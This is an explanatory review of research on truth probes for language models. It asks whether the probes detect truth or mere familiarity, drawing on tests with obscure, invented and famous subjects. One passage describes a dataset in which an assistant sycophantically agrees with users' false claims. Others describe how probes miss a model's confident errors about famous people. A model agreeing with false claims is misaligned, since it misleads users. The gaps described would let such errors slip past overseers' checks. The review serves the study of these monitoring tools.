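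More successes of the kind in the first five rows would add little. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a probe works on every fact the model knows and that it works only on familiar facts. Both possibilities predict success on another familiar dataset, say with a probability of 0.9. After ten such successes, the odds between them are

(0.9 ÷ 0.9)¹⁰ = 1

which is where they started. Now suppose that success on obscure facts the model knows has a probability of 0.9 if the probe works on everything, but 0.3 if it works only on familiar facts. A single success there would change the odds from 1:1 to 3:1.

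CounterFact comes closest to such a test in Marks and Tegmark's collection, but their main results average its scores with those from the other datasets. A probe trained on both sets of number comparisons can be tested on nine other datasets. If each counts equally, a drop of 18 percentage points on CounterFact would lower the average by only 2 points, so the average can be high even if the result on the more obscure subjects is weak.

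The MMLU results are similarly hard to interpret. Bao and colleagues tested probes trained on simple statements on 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. According to Poulis and colleagues, the probes transferred less well to these questions and to TriviaQA than to negated or joined statements. They suggest three possible reasons: the wider range of knowledge, ambiguous questions and the complexity of the task. A fourth could be that the facts are less familiar. Separating this from the other reasons would require questions that differ in familiarity but are equally clear and complex.

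## Do truth probes work on obscure or invented subjects?

Truth probes work on many subjects that most readers would not recognise. It is still unclear how well they work on the most obscure ones, because the published scores average over famous and obscure subjects. The results are less encouraging for invented subjects, because probes trained to classify statements as true or false often do so with high confidence even when the statements are about cities or medicines that do not exist.

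### Real subjects sampled by fame

The Wikidata5M pairs in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* include many subjects that aren't famous. To keep well-known names from filling the dataset, the researchers ranked the subjects by fame and sampled from every tenth of the ranking, with at most 30,000 subjects for each kind of fact.

The pairs cover 37 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces, record labels and political parties. The researchers chose kinds for which a subject normally has only one correct object, so a substituted object would almost always be wrong. They also removed facts whose subject and object share a word, since that word would give the answer away. This left about 576,000 pairs. The test set covers kinds of fact missing from the training data, including marriages and given names, so a probe has to transfer to new kinds of fact as well as new subjects.

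The researchers trained two kinds of linear probe on 20 models from five families. One reads the last token at a single layer, much like Marks and Tegmark's probe. The other reads every layer, scores every token and takes the highest smoothed score. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the every-layer probe has 100,352.

With a million training statements, the every-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.82 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, and 0.944 on the largest, which has 72 billion. (Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training.) If the error is defined as 1 − AUROC, the results closely followed

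error = 0.147 × N^(−0.216)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model's size therefore cut the error by about 14%. The same formula with other constants gives an AUROC of about 0.95 for the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models in the main comparison, and about 0.92 for the largest Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 models.

The number of training statements that the every-layer probe needed also depended heavily on the size of the model:

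| Qwen2.5 model | Statements needed for an AUROC of 0.80 | For 0.85 | For 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 310,000 | Not reached | Not reached |
| 1.5B | 11,000 | 200,000 | Not reached |
| 3B | 3,100 | 8,500 | Not reached |
| 7B | 6,200 | 16,000 | Not reached |
| 14B | 2,100 | 3,700 | 17,000 |
| 32B | 4,700 | 6,800 | 9,900 |
| 72B | 480 | 790 | 2,900 |

None of these models reached 0.95, even with a million statements. The last-token probe learns faster from small datasets. On the 7B model, it needed about 100 statements to make half of its eventual improvement over guessing, while the every-layer probe needed about 2,100.

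These scores are lower than the near-perfect scores probes often get on city statements, but obscure subjects are only one possible reason. The probes also had to handle new kinds of fact, and many of the false objects are similar to the true ones, as with the Army and the Marine Corps.

Clues in the names may have raised the scores. A classifier that saw only the text had an AUROC of 0.85 on given names and 0.61 on another kind of fact in the test set, and the researchers left both kinds in. One given-name pair offers "Gen'ichi" and "Angelo" as the given name of Genichi Kawakami. Other pairs are easy to guess without a spelling clue. A reader who had never heard of the politician A. Boovaraghamoorthy could still choose correctly between the All India Anna Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam and the Nazi party as his party.

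Fame is also an imperfect guide to how familiar a statement's wording is. One test statement says that Katheryn Elizabeth Hudson is married to Russell Edward Brand. She is the singer Katy Perry, who is very famous, but few texts call her Katheryn Elizabeth Hudson. Every subject in Wikidata5M has a Wikipedia article, so even the most obscure tenth are better documented than most people, local businesses or streets.

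### What an average score can hide

Each of these scores covers the whole test set of 36,000 statements, and an overall AUROC of 0.944 is compatible with complete failure on many of the subjects. Suppose that a probe cannot tell true from false for a share p of the subjects, whose statements all get middling scores, and that it is perfect on the rest. A random true statement and a random false one both concern the difficult subjects with probability p², and the probe then ranks them correctly only half the time. It ranks all other combinations correctly, so

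AUROC = 1 − p²/2

With p = 1/3, this gives 0.944. If each tenth of the fame ranking has equal weight, the probe could perform at chance on the three most obscure tenths and still get the published score. Real failures are unlikely to divide so neatly, but only separate scores for each tenth could rule this pattern out.

A second dataset built from the same facts suggests that the model's knowledge matters. To study sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim, the researchers kept only the pairs in which a very small chat model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, accepted the true statement and rejected the false one. About one pair in eight remained. In each example, a user makes one of the two claims and an assistant agrees. The assistant's reply is the same for both claims, so a probe can succeed only by detecting whether the user's claim is true.

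Probes did much better on the filtered facts. On the 72B model, the every-layer probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 with about 2,200 examples, a score it never reached on the unfiltered facts. On the 0.5B model, it needed 5,200 examples to reach 0.80, compared with 310,000 on the unfiltered facts.

The recall explanation predicts this result, because larger models can probably recall facts that even a tiny model gets right. The comparison is imperfect, though. The filter may have favoured facts that are easy to guess from the names, and the claims appear in ten conversational formats instead of plain statements. A small model's correct answers also don't directly measure how often a fact appeared in training.

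### Smaller cities

The City Locations dataset covers the same kind of fact for very large cities and a random sample of smaller ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report results by model and dataset, not by group of cities, but their overall scores are too high for the probes to have failed often on the smaller cities.

They measure performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. Their own probe sorts statements into true, false and neither. On City Locations, its MCC averaged 0.963 across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

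With this mix of labels, an MCC of 0.963 means that the probe misclassified roughly 2.4% of statements. Statements about the randomly chosen cities make up about 38% of the dataset. Even if every mistake concerned one of those cities, the probe would still have classified

1 − 0.024 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 94%

of the statements about them correctly.

This is good evidence that the activations contain usable information about towns the size of Mâcon. It does not show that a probe trained only on famous cities would work on them, because the training data included both groups. Spelling also gives clues to a city's country. The circumflex in "Mâcon" suggests France, and "Dharān", which one false statement places in Ecuador, does not look Spanish.

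### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

The effect of obscurity on a probe should depend on why a model gets rare facts wrong. The model may never have stored them, or it may have stored them but be unable to retrieve them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions for each fact.

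To find out whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to that fact, typically about 100 words, and set it two tasks. In one, the model had to continue the text. In the other, it had to answer a question about the missing fact. Each model gave eight responses to each task. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were correct.

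The test of whether a model knew the fact was stricter, requiring it to answer four questions correctly without the Wikipedia passage. Two asked for the object and two for the subject. For example, the model might have to say which club hosted Oasis's first gig, and which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning before answering. In the leading models, the share of facts stored was only a few percentage points lower for rare facts than for popular ones, but the share recalled was often more than 25 points lower. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

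These results are encouraging for truth probes, because a statement already contains the answer. To judge "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish", a model only has to recognise that "Swedish" fits, not come up with the word. Calderon and colleagues also found that models did worse on questions asking for the subject than on those asking for the object, but that this gap disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice. A model can therefore recognise some answers that it would not produce by itself.

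Ravfogel and colleagues' simplest model shows how a stated answer could help. With all four coefficients at 1, the squared lengths for a true and a false statement are 0 and 4. Suppose that the model can no longer get from the subject to the object, so that β₁ is 0. The squared lengths are then

- for the correct object: (1 − 1)² + (0 − 1)² = 1
- for a wrong object: 1² + 1² + 0² + 1² = 3

If the model can still recall the subject from the object, the difference falls from 4 to 2, so half of the signal remains. This is more plausible for marriages than for cities, because the model may recall a person from the name of their husband or wife but is unlikely to recall Mâcon from "France".

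There are also reasons to doubt that probes would do equally well on rare and popular facts. Calderon and colleagues' storage test gives the model a long passage that may closely resemble its training text, while a truth probe is usually applied to a single sentence. They got their strongest results from leading commercial models and found that smaller models store fewer facts. Most truth-probe research uses smaller, open models because it requires access to the activations.

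Their definitions of storage and knowledge could also exaggerate the difference between them. Suppose a model passes each task with probability 0.9 for popular facts and 0.8 for rare ones, and the results are independent.

| Rule | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored: passes at least one of two tasks | 1 − 0.1² = 99% | 1 − 0.2² = 96% | 3 points |
| Known: passes all four questions | 0.9⁴ = 66% | 0.8⁴ = 41% | 25 points |

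In this example, rarity lowers the success rate on every task by the same amount, yet one gap is eight times as large as the other. In practice, results for the same fact are not independent, so the effect should be smaller. The two rules could still account for some of the difference between storage and recall, and the storage figures may understate how hard rare facts are for a model to recognise.

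### Invented cities, medicines and words

A model cannot have stored any facts about a subject that does not exist. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made up medicines, diseases and ordinary nouns by the same method they used for the invented cities and countries described earlier. For medicines, they started with 500 names and kept 243 after checking them with a program that recognises chemical names and then with Google searches. One of the resulting statements, "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia," is labelled neither true nor false.

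The researchers tested three types of two-way probe, including the difference-in-means probe. These probes learn only from true and false statements and have no label for anything else, so the researchers added conformal prediction as a rule for abstaining. It uses a separate set of true and false statements to find which scores are normal for each label.

For a new statement, the rule discards "true" if the statement's score is among the least typical 10% for true statements, and discards "false" if the score is among the least typical 10% for false statements. If one label is left, that is the probe's answer. If both or neither are left, the statement counts as "neither".

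In the earlier example with famous cities, false statements score 0 on average and true ones score 8, with a standard deviation of 2. Under the rule, scores below about 2.6 would be classified as "false" and scores above about 5.4 as "true". A statement about an invented city should score between those thresholds.

On activations from layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, the difference-in-means probe separated true and false statements about real cities well, but it gave most of the invented statements scores that were normal for true or false statements. The other two-way probes often made the same mistake. Asking the models directly was also unreliable, because they tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, answered "false" too often.

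This failure can lower a probe's overall score a great deal. For three labels, the MCC is

MCC = (c × s − Σ pₖtₖ) ÷ √((s² − Σ pₖ²) × (s² − Σ tₖ²))

where s is the number of statements, c is the number classified correctly, tₖ is the number that have label k, and pₖ is the number that the probe gives label k. City Locations has 2,768 true statements, 2,732 false ones and 1,752 about invented places. If a probe classified every real statement correctly but called half of the invented ones true and half false, its MCC would be only 0.66. A low MCC is therefore not enough to show that a probe does badly on real cities.

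Confident verdicts on invented places are consistent with the recall explanation. If a model has nothing to retrieve about Staakess, it may treat "Marbate" as a mismatch. A probe that accounts for "not" would then label "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" false and the negated version true. The dataset contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, so the probe would split the invented statements between the two labels. Separate results for the affirmative and negated versions would show whether this happens.

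The abstention rule may also fail to abstain on real but obscure subjects. In the earlier example, true statements about obscure cities average 2, and the rule would label about 61% of them false, 35% neither and 4% true.

### What a three-way probe may detect

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad got much better results by including invented statements in the training data. Their probe, sAwMIL, combines three linear probes, one for each label. Each first searches the activations at every token for those that best indicate its label. It keeps high-scoring tokens only if they are in the part of the statement that completes the claim, such as the name of the country, and then trains an ordinary linear classifier on the result. A last step converts the three scores into probabilities.

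A simpler three-way probe that used only the last token also did much better than the two-way probes, although sAwMIL beat it in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on examples of the third label. The two-way probes had no such examples, so the comparison is between probes trained on different data.

The average MCC of sAwMIL depended on both the training and the test dataset:

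| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Word meanings | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Probes trained on cities transferred worst, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest this is because the city dataset is so specialised. The dictionary words cover many more topics and probably vary more in familiarity than cities with at least 30,000 people, so either kind of variety could have helped probes trained on the words transfer better.

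The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a statement can score low on both. This makes it possible to separate unknown claims from false ones.

But a three-way probe could succeed on these datasets by detecting unfamiliar names, without detecting that a claim has no truth value. Every city statement labelled "neither" has an invented city and an invented country, such as "Staakess" and "Marbate", while the names in the other statements are all real. Brzezinka's probes for familiarity show that detecting unfamiliar names is feasible, since they separated famous names from invented ones even on new topics.

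sAwMIL's success therefore does not show how it would classify statements about a real village that the model has not learned about. The village's name might be as unfamiliar to the model as "Staakess", but its country would be as familiar as France. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad themselves say that researchers should check whether invented statements are good stand-ins for facts that a model has not learned.

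They also tested whether the directions affect what a model writes. Just before the model produced the answer, they shifted an activation along a probe's direction, and in a separate run they shifted it the opposite way. They then compared the correct answer with a random sequence of tokens of the same length:

effect = (difference between the two shifts for the correct answer) − (difference between the two shifts for the random tokens)

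Each difference is in log probability. After standardisation, the stronger of two shifts had an average effect of 0.439 for sAwMIL's "true" direction and 0.155 for the difference-in-means direction. The effect was statistically significant in 41 of the 48 combinations for sAwMIL's direction and in 24 for the difference-in-means direction.

These directions influence the model's answers, but the test cannot distinguish truth from association strength, because a direction that strengthened the link between Riga and Latvia would also raise the probability of "Latvia" more than that of random tokens.

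### Relabelling invented statements as true

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach to familiarity by changing what counts as true, using 21 models and the same three topics. It compares invented statements with statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Neither kind is true of the real world, but many of the fictional names probably appeared in the models' training data.

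They first trained sAwMIL to separate true statements from everything else, including false, fictional and invented ones. They then moved one group, such as the invented statements, to the "true" side and trained the probe again. Both versions classified the same true statements about real subjects, which were not in the training data. The main measure was

retraction rate = (true statements accepted before but not after) ÷ (true statements accepted before)

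If a probe accepted 200 true statements at first and rejected 30 of them after the change, the retraction rate would be 15%.

In a parallel experiment, the researchers included 100 statements from the chosen group in the prompt, then asked the model whether a real statement was true, false or neither. The models often withdrew more than half of their earlier "true" answers. Invented statements generally had a greater effect than familiar fiction, especially in the prompting experiments.

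Spelling is unlikely to explain this difference by itself. Dies and colleagues built one set of invented names from the letter patterns of real names and another from those of fictional names. They also compared the activations and the probabilities the models assigned to the text, and concluded that such surface features could not fully explain the difference.

The groups were not always the same size. The city data has 700 fictional statements but 1,752 invented ones based on real names, so moving the invented group changes more of the probe's training labels. The comparison is fairer for word meanings, which have 2,448 fictional statements and 2,394 invented ones based on fictional names. In the prompting experiments, the model received 100 statements in either case.

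The experiments measure how stable a probe's judgements are, not how accurate they are on obscure facts. The unfamiliar names appear in the training data or the prompt, while the test statements are all about real subjects. The retraction rate also excludes any true statement that the probe rejected from the start. A probe that accepted only 10 of 100 true statements about obscure towns, and still accepted the same 10 after the change, would have a retraction rate of zero.

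The smaller contrast in the probing experiments still counts against the strongest version of the familiarity explanation, in which probes mainly detect whether a subject is familiar. Suppose that one number in the activations measures familiarity, and that it is 8 for real and fictional subjects and 2 for invented ones. Suppose also that the five sets of statements (true, false, fictional and two about invented subjects) are the same size.

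| | Average for the "true" group | Average for the other group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 8 | (8 + 8 + 2 + 2) ÷ 4 = 5 | +3 |
| After moving one invented set to "true" | (8 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5 | (8 + 8 + 2) ÷ 3 = 6 | −1 |

Familiarity makes a difference-in-means probe more likely to call a statement true before the change and less likely afterwards. A probe that relied mainly on familiarity would begin to reject true statements about real cities, and moving the invented statements would disrupt it far more than moving the fictional ones. If moving the invented statements is only modestly more disruptive, the probe must be using something else that separates true statements from false ones.

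Weaker versions of the explanation remain possible. A probe might detect truth but get a much fainter signal for obscure subjects, and it could still be stable on the facts it classifies confidently. The prompting results are harder to interpret, because a model given 100 statements about places that do not exist may reasonably answer "neither" more often.

Dies and colleagues also grouped the true statements that lost their "true" verdict by their activations, and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, suggest what distinguished them from similar statements that kept it. Obscure concepts, technical terms and ambiguity came up repeatedly. The analysis was exploratory, and a statement can have all three features at once, but the results suggest that judgements about obscure subjects are among the least stable.

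## When a model errs about a famous subject, does a probe notice?

Probes miss many of these errors. They are good at detecting answers a model makes up about people who rarely appear in its training data, but they do much worse when the model recognises the person and gives a wrong fact about them.

The probes discussed here judge answers that the model wrote itself. The model gives one answer about each subject, and its answers about famous subjects are more often right, so popularity can help such a probe in a way it cannot with balanced pairs. When Cheang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B about thousands of people, it answered correctly for 52% of the most popular group and 5% of the least popular. With 100 answers from each group, a rule that accepted every answer about a popular person and rejected every answer about an obscure one would be right in 52 + 95 = 147 cases out of 200, or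 73.5%, without using the content of the answers.

### Two kinds of error

Cheang and colleagues built 12,293 queries from Wikidata, each about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The model completed prompts such as "The name of the father of [subject] is" with its most probable continuation. The researchers avoided facts such as citizenship, which a model can often guess from a name.

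They then sorted the wrong answers by how much each one depended on the subject. To do this, they blocked attention to the subject's name, so that the model had to complete the sentence without using what it had retrieved about the person. They compared the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the block, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), with m = (p + q)/2

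Here p is a token's probability before the block and q its probability afterwards. D is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of probabilities have no overlap. For example, suppose the model gives two names probabilities of 90% and 10%. D is about 0.15 if the block changes these to 50% and 50%, but only 0.004 if it changes them to 85% and 15%.

Cheang and colleagues called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its D was above the average D for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. An example of an associated hallucination is the claim that Obama was born in Chicago. An unassociated hallucination might be the claim that Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has little information, was born in Portland.

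Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The proportions were similar for Mistral 7B, another open model. They depended strongly on popularity, which Cheang and colleagues measured by monthly Wikipedia page views:

| Llama 3 8B | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular of three groups | 5% | 1% | 94% |
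| Most popular of three groups | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors therefore make up about 1% of all errors in the least popular group and 29% (14 ÷ 48) in the most popular. Most errors are unassociated even for popular people.

### What the probes could detect

For each kind of error, Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and tested them on 200 of each. One probe used the model's activations at the last token, where the model predicts its answer. Others used the activations at the subject's name or the attention from the last token to the name. For comparison, they tried to detect errors from the answer's probability and from page views alone. In a separate test, they generated five answers to each prompt and measured how well the answers agreed.

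| Signal, with AUROC for Llama 3 8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views alone | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The last-token probe appears very good at detecting unassociated errors (AUROC 0.92 on Mistral 7B), but page views alone work nearly as well, so much of the probe's success could come from distinguishing famous people from obscure ones. Page views don't help detect associated errors, which mostly concern people as popular as those in the correct answers. The probe does only slightly better than guessing on these errors (AUROC 0.63 on Mistral 7B).

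At the usual threshold, the last-token probe for unassociated errors caught 87% of those errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. The probe for associated errors caught 60% of its errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers.

When a test set contains both kinds of error, its AUROC is the average of the two scores, weighted by how common each kind is. If a single probe matched both scores at every level of popularity, its AUROC for the most popular group would be

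0.71 × 0.93 + 0.29 × 0.69 = 0.86

compared with about 0.93 for the least popular. This is probably too optimistic. Training one probe on a mixture of errors reduced its AUROC on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8. Within a single popularity group, a probe would also gain much less from detecting fame. Cheang and colleagues don't report how well their probes detect unassociated errors about popular people, so 0.93 may overstate how easy those errors are to catch.

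Training the model to refuse gave a similar result. After training on unassociated errors, Llama 3 8B refused 82% of the queries that had produced such errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. That was close to its 29.5% refusal rate on queries it had originally answered correctly.

### How the sorting rule affects the scores

The rule sorts errors by the model's reliance on the subject, which the activations also reflect. A probe could therefore separate correct answers from either kind of error without detecting truth.

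Suppose that half of the correct answers have a D above the average and half below it. Suppose also that associated errors are distributed like the upper half of the correct answers, and unassociated errors like the lower half. Every associated error then has a higher D than half of the correct answers, and it has an even chance of exceeding a random one from the other half. A probe that detected only reliance could learn to treat high reliance as a sign of error, with an AUROC of

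½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75

The probe could reach the same score on unassociated errors by treating low reliance as a sign of error. In this example, the sorting rule makes the two kinds of error equally easy to detect, so it alone does not explain the gap between 0.93 and 0.69. Unassociated errors must differ from correct answers by more than the rule requires.

The example also casts some doubt on the 0.69, because part of that score could come from the unusually high reliance on the subject that defines associated errors. But a probe that read attention to the subject, which should reflect that reliance fairly directly, reached only 0.58.

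Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention strongly affects associated errors by definition, so they added other tests. They corrupted the activations at the subject's name and, separately, at the last token. Each change affected correct answers and associated errors similarly, and unassociated errors much less. At layer 25, the last-token activations for unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, while those for associated errors and correct answers overlapped.

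They conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. The evidence about recall is good. The claim about truth is less secure, because the last-token probe read only the final layer, and earlier research often found the strongest truth signal in the middle layers. A probe on another layer might separate associated errors better. The queries also cover only four facts about people.

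A probe can miss an error even when it reads the model correctly. If the model has learned only that Obama comes from Chicago, its activations may contain nothing that marks "Chicago" as wrong. The probe would then accurately reflect what the model has learned but be useless for checking facts.

### What carries over to curated statements

Cheang and colleagues' results apply only partly to probes trained on curated statements, which they did not test. The dataset supplies the wrong object in a curated false statement, whereas the wrong object in a model's own error comes from the same recall process that a probe might use to check it.

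Suppose that a model wrongly recalls Chicago as Obama's birthplace, and that a probe detects whether a claim matches what the model recalls:

| Claim about Obama's birthplace | How the claim arises | Matches recall? | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | Random false object in a dataset | No | False, which is correct |
| Honolulu | True object in a dataset | No | False, which is wrong |
| Chicago | The model's own answer | Yes | True, which is wrong |

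Datasets rarely include the last case. With 100 cities to choose from, a randomly chosen wrong city would match the model's mistake only one time in 99. A probe could therefore score well on curated statements and still accept most of the model's own confident errors. If the dataset contains only facts that the model knows, the second case also disappears, and the probe's score could be nearly perfect.

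Cheang and colleagues' results support the recall explanation because they show that wrong recall can produce much the same activations as correct recall. In their tests, page views detect unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87 when a model writes the answers, but balanced pairs remove that advantage.

The point at which a probe reads the activations could also matter. The last-token probe read them just before the model answered, while a probe on a curated statement reads them after the object, when the model could process the whole claim. Some errors that look like correct answers at the earlier point might be easier to detect later.

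### Testing probes on plausible errors

Servedio and colleagues tested classifiers on false statements closer to those a model would write. They began with a harder version of the True-False dataset. One false sentence in the original gave the crocodile's habitat as "various", and the new version changed this to grassland or savanna.

Their filter for facts the model seemed not to know kept a fact only if its true version was among the most plausible tenth of the alternatives. Together with a narrower choice of city sentences, this reduced the dataset considerably:

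| Topic | Original sentences | Harder version for Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 674 |
| Inventions | 876 | 336 |
| Companies | 1,200 | 326 |
| Elements | 930 | 118 |
| Animals | 1,008 | 116 |

Training classifiers on the harder sentences instead of the original ones raised their average accuracy on the harder version only from 0.74 to 0.77, so unsuitable training data was not the main problem. Some of the mistakes were about familiar subjects. One classifier rejected the statement that mercury is liquid at room temperature and used in thermometers. In another result, the claim that tellurium's atomic number is 82, which is lead's, was rated almost certainly true.

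The filter is only a rough test of knowledge. Servedio and colleagues note that models often assign similar perplexity to seen and unseen sentences. The models also assign higher probability to certain objects whatever the subject, so a true sentence can pass the filter even if the model has not learned the fact.

### Facts from TriviaQA

The second dataset contains statements written by the models. Servedio and colleagues gave each model questions from TriviaQA, generated ten answers to each, and had GPT-4o mini compare them with the reference answer. They kept a question only if about half of the answers were correct. For Llama 2 7B, this produced almost 5,000 statements from 14 quiz websites. They trained classifiers on the statements from 13 of the websites and tested them on those from the remaining one.

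These statements avoid the popularity problem because each question produces both true and false answers. The false answers are also more plausible than random substitutions. When asked about Guinevere, Llama 2 7B sometimes said her husband was Arthur and sometimes said he was Lancelot, who is just as familiar and closely associated with her.

Average accuracy was low. For Llama 2 7B, it ranged from 0.56 in the last layer to 0.59 in layer 16, where the same kind of classifier had scored 0.83 on the original True-False topics. For OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, it was between 0.56 and 0.58. Choosing a better threshold did not improve accuracy.

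Classifiers trained on the original True-False dataset transferred just as poorly. With OPT-6.7B, they averaged 0.54 to 0.58 on the TriviaQA statements. With Llama 2 7B, they scored between 0.49 and 0.54 on statements made from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. They scored between 0.44 and 0.61 on statements about five topics from SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

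A classifier gave inconsistent results on a TriviaQA example about Roquefort. It correctly accepted the statement that the cheese is made from sheep's milk (score 0.79), but it also accepted the false claim that Roquefort is made from cow's milk (0.85) and narrowly rejected a reworded version of the true statement.

Mistakes by GPT-4o mini are unlikely to explain the low scores. If 10% of its labels were wrong at random, a classifier with a measured accuracy of 0.594 would have a real accuracy of

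(0.594 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 0.62

The choice of questions is a more serious limitation. A model that gives the right answer only half the time may not have learned the fact well enough for a probe to detect a clear mismatch, so these results do not show that probes fail on facts the model has learned well. The selection also excludes the worst kind of error about a famous subject, because a model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would appear not to have learned the fact at all.

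Servedio and colleagues got better results when they repeated a test by Azaria and Mitchell. In that test, OPT-6.7B read a true statement and wrote the next sentence, which three people then checked. On the resulting 245 statements, a classifier on layer 28 had an AUROC of 0.77 but an accuracy of only 0.64. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.83 increased accuracy to 0.72, so the classifier had been labeling too many false statements as true.

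The two tests show different problems, because a better threshold recovered some of the lost accuracy on the 245 statements but none on TriviaQA. Subject familiarity might help explain the difference. The 245 statements did not include both a right and a wrong answer to each question, so a classifier could have gained from detecting which subjects were familiar.

### Small losses on less famous people

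The strongest evidence that a probe can work across levels of popularity comes from Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*. They trained a probe with about 25 million parameters to find the separate claims in a model's answer and score how uncertain each one is. Part of their test used biographies written by Qwen3-14B:

| Monthly page views of the person | Biographies | Claims | AUROC |
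|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | 52 | 1,386 | 0.953 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 84 | 2,150 | 0.951 |
| Fewer than 10,000 | 64 | 1,416 | 0.937 |

The probe's AUROC falls by only 0.016 from the most popular group to the least. Each score compares claims within a single group, so differences in fame between the groups cannot have produced these scores. The probe must also distinguish between claims about the same person, since a biography usually contains many claims. The small drop counts against the idea that a probe's signal largely disappears for less popular subjects.

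However, Zhang and colleagues selected test examples to cover different levels of uncertainty, which made the groups more alike than they would normally be. Average uncertainty was about 0.3 in every test group, compared with 0.16 for the most popular people and 0.48 for the least popular in the original training data. AUROC does not depend directly on the share of uncertain claims, but the selection could have changed which obscure people and claims appeared in the test.

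The labels are a bigger limitation, because they measure consistency instead of truth. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues generated 20 more answers and had another model judge whether each of these supported or contradicted each claim in the original answer. A claim's label was

uncertainty = contradictions ÷ (contradictions + supporting answers)

If the model makes the same mistake every time, the uncertainty is 0 and the claim counts as reliable, a problem Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. It is likely to affect associated errors in particular, because Cheang and colleagues found that agreement among answers detected them with an AUROC of only 0.62.

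Five human annotators judged 2,000 claims and found 18.6% of them wrong. Labelling a claim as wrong when its uncertainty was at least 0.5 matched their judgements 89.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the claims labelled wrong were correct.

If these figures all describe the same sample, about 14% of the claims were above the cut-off. Wrong claims above it then make up about 11% of the sample and wrong claims below it about 7%, so roughly 40% of the errors fell on the reliable side of the cut-off. Some of these errors may have appeared in only a little over half of the relevant answers, but a probe that correctly flagged them would still be penalized for many of them.

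The probe is somewhat useful for finding errors. When Zhang and colleagues discarded the 20% of claims that it rated most uncertain, the share that people judged wrong fell from 18.6% to 10.5%. They did not break this result down by popularity, so it does not show how many errors about famous people remained.

### Recognising a person without knowing the facts

Two studies of Polish models measured familiarity separately from answer correctness. In the first, Brzezinka read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Without labelled training examples, a measure of how concentrated the activations were distinguished famous athletes from real but obscure ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97 in all four Bielik models.

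It was much harder to predict which answers about the famous athletes were wrong. Brzezinka generated five answers about each athlete, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them, allowing harmless omissions but not invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

A linear probe on the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.93 when an athlete counted as correct only if all five answers passed. But only nine of the 42 famous athletes failed this test, so the estimate is unreliable. The split was most even on the smallest model, with 19 athletes counted as correct and 23 as incorrect. The probe there scored 0.58, lower than the 0.68 it reached after one random shuffle of the labels.

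Agreement among the five answers seemed to predict errors better, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. But that figure covers all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones. It may depend heavily on the difference between athletes the model recognises and those it does not, so it is not directly comparable with the probe's scores on famous athletes.

In the second study, Brzezinka tested whether familiarity alone could predict errors. He trained a probe to distinguish popular people and places from invented ones, without giving it any examples of true or false claims. He then used it on 240 other real subjects, spread evenly across ten levels of popularity. Bielik-11B's share of correct answers rose from 6% at the lowest level to 68% at the highest.

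The familiarity probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.76, which subjects Bielik-11B would mostly get wrong. A similar score from a truth probe on the same answers would therefore be little evidence that the probe detected truth. The familiarity probe's score on Qwen3-14B was higher, at 0.91, but that model was mostly correct about only seven subjects. Familiarity still helped predict errors in both models after Brzezinka accounted for page views and subject category, so the activations contained useful information that page views did not.

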